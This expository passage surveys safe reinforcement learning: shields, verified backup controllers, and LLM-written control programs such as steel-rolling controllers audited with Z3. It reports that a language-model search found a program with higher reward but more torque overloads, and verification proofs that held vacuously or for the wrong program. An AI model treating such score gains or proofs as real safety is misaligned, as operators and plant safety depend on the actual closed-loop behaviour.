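Xiong and Jagannathan, two of the four developers of the 2019 method, later ran its tool on 20 other systems, all linear with random noise. The tool found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them.

They trace part of the problem to imitation. They trained one network only to keep a pendulum safe and another to keep it both safe and moving, then fitted 50 linear programs to each. The tool verified 35 of the programs fitted to the first network and none of those fitted to the second. A program that imitates a network also picks up behaviour that serves the task but makes safety harder to prove.

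Xiong and Jagannathan therefore build the backup without using the network. They use a standard method from control engineering to generate linear controllers that bring the system to rest. They then search for a sequence of these controllers that keeps the system safe, allowing a switch every 100 steps. They verified systems with up to 896 state variables in under an hour on average, though the largest consisted of 32 independent, slightly altered copies of one helicopter. The method handles only linear systems, and the proofs cover 500 or 1,000 steps.

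They also used these backups during training and saw no violations. The shielded learner ended with a higher reward than an unshielded one on 19 of 23 systems, perhaps because the shield kept it away from states where it would only collect penalties.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a simple linear controller can hold the system inside a small region around a rest point. For any other state, a computer simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. The state counts as safe if the simulated run stays safe and reaches the small region within a set time. All the states that pass this test form a large invariant, which nobody has to write down as a formula.

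Each check follows a single run from a known state, so it needs no over-approximation. The part of the backup that steers towards the small region can therefore be an unverified neural network, which removes much of the reason for writing the backup as a program. Yun and colleagues report no safety violations in tests that included a quadrotor with ten state variables. Their guarantee requires the simulation to match the real system, and it assumes that the system's motion is known and not random.

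### When the model is wrong

Like the earlier proofs, these guarantees hold only for the model. In the invented example, if x actually grows by half at each step instead of a fifth, the same program gives x′ = 1.1·x, and a run that starts at 1 passes 2 on the eighth step.

The 2019 proofs use a simplified model that treats each system's rate of change as constant for 0.01 seconds at a time. Zhu and colleagues can allow for some error by adding a disturbance with fixed limits. They suggest estimating those limits by fitting a normal distribution to measurements, but a normal distribution has no limits, so the real disturbance may occasionally exceed the ones they choose.

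*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) replaces REVEL's handwritten model with a learned one. The method uses the learned model to look a few steps ahead. It then chooses the action closest to the network's among those that leave a safe way to continue. If the model's prediction is off by more than its stated error with probability at most δ per step, the state i steps ahead is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. This guarantee covers only the steps within the look-ahead.

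Because the new method replaces proof with a probabilistic guarantee, violations can still occur. It had violations during training on eight of REVEL's ten tasks, ranging from 2 on one obstacle task to 1,861 on the other. On average, it still had 89% fewer violations than CPO.

Other methods learn different parts of the shield. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* learns the model as formulas and computes reachable sets from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with a linear backup whose invariant is known in advance. *RECREG* (2026) learns the backup as well, so its safe regions are only probabilistic.

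*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a handwritten model but leaves its uncertain numbers unspecified. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point. A train at speed v that can brake at a rate of at least b needs a distance of v²/(2b), so the shield's invariant is that at least this much track remains. An expert proves once, with a proof assistant, that the shield is safe for any valid lower bound on b. Measurements then raise the bound while the train runs. At 40 metres per second, for example, a train with a bound of 0.5 m/s² must start braking 1,600 metres before the stopping point. If measurements raise the bound to 0.8 m/s², the distance falls to 1,000 metres. The measurements are noisy, so this guarantee is also probabilistic, but Feng and colleagues can set how small the risk of a wrong bound must be.

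## Steel-rolling programs written by a language model

Most of the searches described so far choose programs from a small language that someone designed for the task. Researchers now often have a large language model write the controller in an ordinary language such as Python. A simulator scores each program, and the language model uses the results to write a better one. Researchers don't have to design a grammar, and the search can draw on what the language model learned in training about programming and the task. But Python programs can contain arrays, loops and helper functions, which make them harder to verify.

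In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used this method for hot steel rolling, then tried to verify the programs it produced. In hot rolling, a mill squeezes a heated slab between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. The steel should also finish at a target temperature and grain size (the size of the metal's crystals, which affects its strength).

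Before each pass, the controller reads ten numbers: the current and target thickness, temperature and grain size, the rolling force, the torque on the rollers, the mill's limit on how much one pass may remove, and the number of passes so far. It then sets three things:

- the reduction, which is the thickness to remove, from 0 to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm
- the waiting time between passes, from 1 to 120 seconds
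- the rolling speed, at one of seven levels

A mask marks each possible reduction as allowed or blocked. The simulator also ignores any reduction below 1 mm, which leaves the slab unchanged but still counts as a pass. An episode ends when the slab reaches its target thickness, or after 25 passes.

The reward has five parts. Each pass loses 5 points. Progress towards the target grain size earns a bonus. Each pass also scores between −5 and 10 points for how well it uses the mill's capacity, with a deduction if it exceeds the force or torque limit. At the end, the grain size and the temperature each score between −2 and 25 points, depending on how close they are to their targets.

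### How the search works

The language model, in nearly all runs Gemini 2.5 Pro, starts with the source code of the task and its reward, along with notes on the metallurgy of this steel. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model describes three strategies in words.
2. It picks one and explains why.
3. It writes the strategy as a Python function, with up to three attempts at repair if the code crashes.
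4. The simulator runs the function on eight rolling jobs and returns the reward for each, broken down by component, along with the final errors and any blocked actions.

In the next round, the language model usually makes a small change to the best program so far. If several rounds bring no improvement, it is prompted to try a completely different strategy. These radical changes were unreliable. In one run, three of the four scored between −80 and −89.

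Siboni and colleagues made 52 runs with 730 rounds in total. Half the runs produced their best program by round four. The median run's best program scored 30.4, below the 41.0 of a simple hand-written controller, though many runs stopped early. Only one run produced the best program overall, which scored 55.5.

The feedback did help. Siboni and colleagues used the records of these runs to estimate what a budget of 40 rounds would achieve. The expected best score was 36.4 for 40 separate one-round runs and 45.4 for the best way of dividing the budget into longer runs. They also ran a separate campaign of 15 fresh searches, each 5 to 40 rounds long, whose best program scored 51.6. The 174 programs they audited are the 156 from this campaign and 18 from the run that found the best program.

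### A better score with more overloads

The hand-written controller removes 80% of the mill's limit in each pass until the slab is close to its target. It always waits ten seconds and sets the speed from the temperature error. This is how it compares with the best program from the search:

| | Hand-written | Best from search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward on the 8 search jobs | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Mean reward on 81 test jobs | 46.7 | 60.9 |
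| Mean temperature error | 38.8 K | 7.7 K |
| Mean grain-size error | 7.8 µm | 6.3 µm |
| Force violations on the test jobs | 3 | 2 |
| Torque violations on the test jobs | 1 | 11 |

The search improved the reward by about a third but also increased the number of violations from 4 to 13. The reward penalises overloads but, like the collision penalties discussed earlier, doesn't forbid them. An overload can lower the reward for a pass by at most 15 points, while a good final temperature is worth up to 27 points more than a bad one. The published excerpt of the program slows the rollers when the force is high but doesn't take torque into account, which may be why most of the violations involve torque.

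Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that a more carefully engineered controller could narrow the gap in reward. They did not compare their programs with neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

### What the audit proved

The audit checks each program against 11 written requirements. Static checks search the source code for faults such as file access or unguarded divisions. Interval analysis follows the range of each variable through the arithmetic to see whether the outputs can leave their permitted ranges. The solver Z3 then tries to prove requirements for all inputs within set ranges, and the audit tests what Z3 can't handle on 207 inputs, 200 of them random. The full audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

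Z3 proved that all 174 programs meet three safety requirements: the reduction never takes the slab below its target thickness, never exceeds the mill's limit on reductions, and is never negative.

These proofs owe little to the programs. The mask allows a reduction only if

reduction ≤ min(mill's limit, 0.7 × thickness, thickness − target)

so any reduction it allows meets all three requirements. Every one of the 174 programs works out its reduction from the mask array, in ways that Z3's translator can't follow. As Siboni and colleagues describe the method, Z3 instead shows that every allowed reduction is safe, while the tests check that the programs respect the mask. The simulator enforces the mask anyway. A program that picked allowed reductions at random would therefore have the same three proofs, and so would one that always requested zero.

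The proofs also leave out the force and torque that result from each action, so the best program could pass the audit and still cause 13 violations. To prove that the program never overloads the mill, a verifier would need a model of how steel responds to rolling. Like the proofs about the racing car, these cover only the controller's output, not the closed-loop system.

They also don't cover programs that crash, because they apply only when the program returns an answer. Programs from one of the 15 searches crashed when the mill's limit was 60 mm, because they tried to read an entry past the end of the list of reductions, which stops at 50 mm. The audit had assumed limits of 20 to 50 mm. Siboni and colleagues excluded the five episodes that crashed from their results instead of counting them as failures.

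The other eight requirements describe sensible behaviour. One is that the controller should wait longer when the grain is too fine, since grains grow between passes. Z3 proved that 98 programs do this. In the tests, 53% of the programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature.

### A program that stops making progress

Siboni and colleagues then tried the programs on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. The best program failed to finish five of them. In one, it had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm but stopped making progress at 5.400015 mm.

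Slightly simplified, the program chooses its reduction like this:

```
if 0 < remaining ≤ allowed then remaining
else if grain > 2·target_grain then thickness·(1 − e^(−0.8))
else if grain > target_grain then thickness·(1 − e^(−0.4))
else thickness·(1 − e^(−0.1))
```

Here "remaining" is the thickness still to remove and "allowed" is the largest reduction that the mask allows. The first line is meant to finish the job in one pass. The stall happens as follows:

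1. The remaining thickness is 5.400015 − 2 = 3.400015 mm.
2. Reductions come in tenths of a millimetre, so the largest one allowed is 3.4 mm. The first test fails by 0.000015 mm.
3. The grain is already fine enough, so the last line applies. It gives 5.400015 × 0.095 = 0.51, which rounds to 0.5 mm.
4. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab doesn't change. The program reads the same state, makes the same request and repeats this until the episode ends.

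The mask never allows more than the remaining thickness, so the first test succeeds only if the two numbers are exactly equal. They should normally match, because slabs start at a whole number of millimetres and each pass removes a whole number of tenths, but a tiny numerical error is enough to make them differ. This does no harm on a thick slab, because the program makes another real pass and repeats the test. Once the slab is thinner than about 10 mm, however, the last line requests less than 1 mm and the program is stuck.

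The average reward partly hides this failure. Across all 42 jobs, the best program averaged 41.8 and the hand-written controller 37.2. On the six jobs with targets of 2 to 4 mm, the program averaged −17.2 and the controller 33.1. A stalled program loses 5 points for every wasted pass, so the reward would have discouraged the fault if it had appeared during the search.

The three safety requirements cover only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid specification. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line progress requirement that would have caught the stall:

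whenever remaining ≥ 1 mm and allowed ≥ 1 mm, reduction ≥ 1 mm

The audit covered only targets of 5 to 15 mm, so it missed the stall, but the same fault occurs within that range. With a 5 mm target, the program requests a reduction of 2.0 mm when the slab is 7.00 mm thick, but only 0.7 mm when it is 7.05 mm thick. The 0.7 mm request breaks the progress requirement.

Checking the requirement may be harder than writing it. Siboni and colleagues suggest treating the mask as in the safety proofs. That works when every allowed reduction meets the requirement, but here a reduction of 0.5 mm is allowed and fails it. The check would have to model the reduction the program actually chooses, which the Z3 translator couldn't do for any of the 174. Testing 200 random states would probably miss the fault too, because only about 1.5 in 10,000 states drawn uniformly from the audited ranges have a thin enough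 slab and fine enough grain to trigger it. The chance of including at least one such state is about 3%.

The requirement also doesn't guarantee that the program finishes the job. A controller that removes 1 mm in every pass meets the requirement, but removes only 25 mm of the 98 mm this job needed before the episode ends.

Siboni and colleagues' remedy is to keep several programs, simulate them all on each new job and use the one that does best. Between them, four programs from the best run finished 41 of the 42 jobs, and four from the restart campaign finished all 42. This is a sound way to avoid stalls within the model, because the start state is known and the simulation is deterministic.

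### A proof about the wrong program

The audit tool also had errors. One requirement is that a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. An early version of the tool reported that Z3 had proved this for 63 programs, including the best one. But the best program violates the requirement, because the reduction it requests drops from 2.0 mm to 0.7 mm when the slab gets slightly thicker.

The mistake was in the translation from Python into logic. In outline, the relevant code looks like this:

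```
cut = 0
cut = choose_from_mask(...)
return cut
```

The translator couldn't handle the second line, so it kept the old value and gave Z3 a program that always returns zero. A constant never decreases as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 correctly proved the requirement for that program. A sound verifier's "safe" verdict applies to the program that will run only if the verifier analysed that program.

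In another check, the tool compared a fixed formula with itself instead of two outputs of the controller. It therefore "proved" the waiting-time requirement for all 174 programs, while the corrected tool could prove it for only 98. Testing also wrongly flagged 22 programs as faulty, because the masks it used didn't quite match the simulator's.

Siboni and colleagues found these errors while auditing all 174 programs and corrected them before reporting their main results. If the translator can't follow an assignment, it now treats the variable as unknown. As a result, Z3 doesn't prove the thickness requirement for any of the programs. The tests found violations in 13 programs but missed the violation in the best program.

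### Other controllers judged by their scores

Most similar work relies on test scores alone, even when it presents verification as an advantage of programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to evolve a 59-line program for landing a simulated spacecraft. The program succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for a network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214). Each score in the search came from ten episodes. If the final success rates also came from ten episodes each, the program made only one more successful landing than the network. Guo and colleagues write that such programs can be "formally verified", but they don't verify any. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) likewise calls its programs "verifiable" and reports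 performance comparable to PPO on two control benchmarks.

A language model can also write only a program's structure and leave the numerical values to another search, much as earlier methods separated architectures from parameters. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robots in *Code to Control*. For video games, their model wrote complete programs and revised them after each episode. In one Pong revision, the model changed the program to aim the paddle at where the ball would be instead of where it was, and the score rose from −8 to 18. But 72% of the game episodes scored below the best program found so far in the same run, so the search has to save its best program separately.

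More recent studies use coding agents, which are language models that run commands and carry out their own experiments. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let an agent read the simulator's source code. The agent's programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less trial and error. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) report that agents' programs matched or beat the best neural controller on 10 of 13 fluid-flow control problems.

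The kind of feedback matters a great deal on long tasks. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had agents write a program for a survival game with nine levels. When the agents received only results for whole episodes, the program reached the last level in 0.29% of 2,048 new game worlds. The figure rose to 50.49% after they received more detailed feedback, such as whether a change made from a saved point in the game helped the program reach the last level.

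*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependable such controllers are. Agents had an hour to write a controller without neural networks. The controller then had to pass on 40 start conditions the agents had not seen. For three simulated walking and hopping robots, this meant moving the robot a set distance and earning at least 90% of a trained network's return. Agents succeeded in one of nine sessions on the hopper and in three of nine on each of the other two, the two-legged walker and the humanoid.

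All three successful humanoid controllers failed every test run when the motors were 20% weaker. When the task explicitly required robustness as well as speed, two of nine sessions produced a controller that passed, while a network trained under varied physics failed. On a separate test with strong pushes, another network passed and all nine agent sessions failed.

Of the 115 sessions that failed across the whole benchmark, 42 had passed their last check on the five start conditions that the agent could see. Five successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 45%, and forty in a row lower that bound to 7.2%. Wei and colleagues state that their tests are not proof.

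### Methods that do verify

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) verifies the closed-loop system. A language model proposes a certificate and, if the system needs one, a controller. For safety, the certificate is a barrier, a boundary that no run from the start set can cross. It plays the same role as the invariants used for shields.

One of their examples has two state variables and two control inputs. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed this controller:

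u₀ = −x₁ / (1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂ / (1 + x₂²)

Its barrier is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. To prove safety, the verifier has to establish four facts:

1. The control inputs stay within their limits of −1 and 1. They never exceed 0.5 in size.
2. Every start state lies inside the circle.
3. Every unsafe state lies outside it. The nearest one is about 1.83 from the origin.
4. Everywhere on the circle, the system moves inwards.

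Solvers such as Z3 quickly proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The method therefore passed it to another language-model agent, which succeeded on its third attempt at writing a proof in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant that checks every step with a small trusted program.

The proof shows that 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle and positive inside it, increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle. The controller contributes at least 1 to this rate, the system's own motion subtracts at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative.

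If a proof fails, the language model receives the counterexample or the unfinished proof and tries again. The method verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt. Not all of these problems involve designing a controller, and the controllers are formulas rather than long Python programs. *BarrierBench* (2025) had already combined language models and solvers in a similar way, but without Lean.

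Other methods limit the kind of controller or system so that existing tools can supply the guarantee. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn plain-language requirements into an optimisation problem. A standard solver then computes a linear controller and a proven bound on how strongly disturbances can affect the system. The method worked on all 14 test systems, which had two to four state variables and linear equations of motion.

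*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies the idea to small neural networks by having the language model write their weights directly. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that the network meets a requirement in a given probabilistic model of the task. In one run, further adjustment raised the network's agreement with the best actions to 98.4% but made it violate the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the network met the requirement again.

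A language model can also write the specification, but then the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and its check. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns an instruction into a specification and a robot program, and a solver checks the program against the specification. The solver checks the logic of the program's steps, not the robot's physical motion. The robot also explores when information is missing, and the full method raised task success by 46.2% over an earlier method.

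Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, found a case where this kind of check missed a serious error. They tested programs for industrial equipment such as conveyors and grippers by running them against a simulated plant. One program was supposed to release a workpiece onto a receiver, but first waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece. The receiver could confirm this only after the release, so the program waited forever. It had passed its formal checks because the properties it was checked against, also generated by a language model, contained the same mistake.

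Kim and colleagues tested four methods that combine program generation with various checks. None consistently beat having the same language model, GPT-5.5, write the program directly without those checks, which succeeded in 84% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones.
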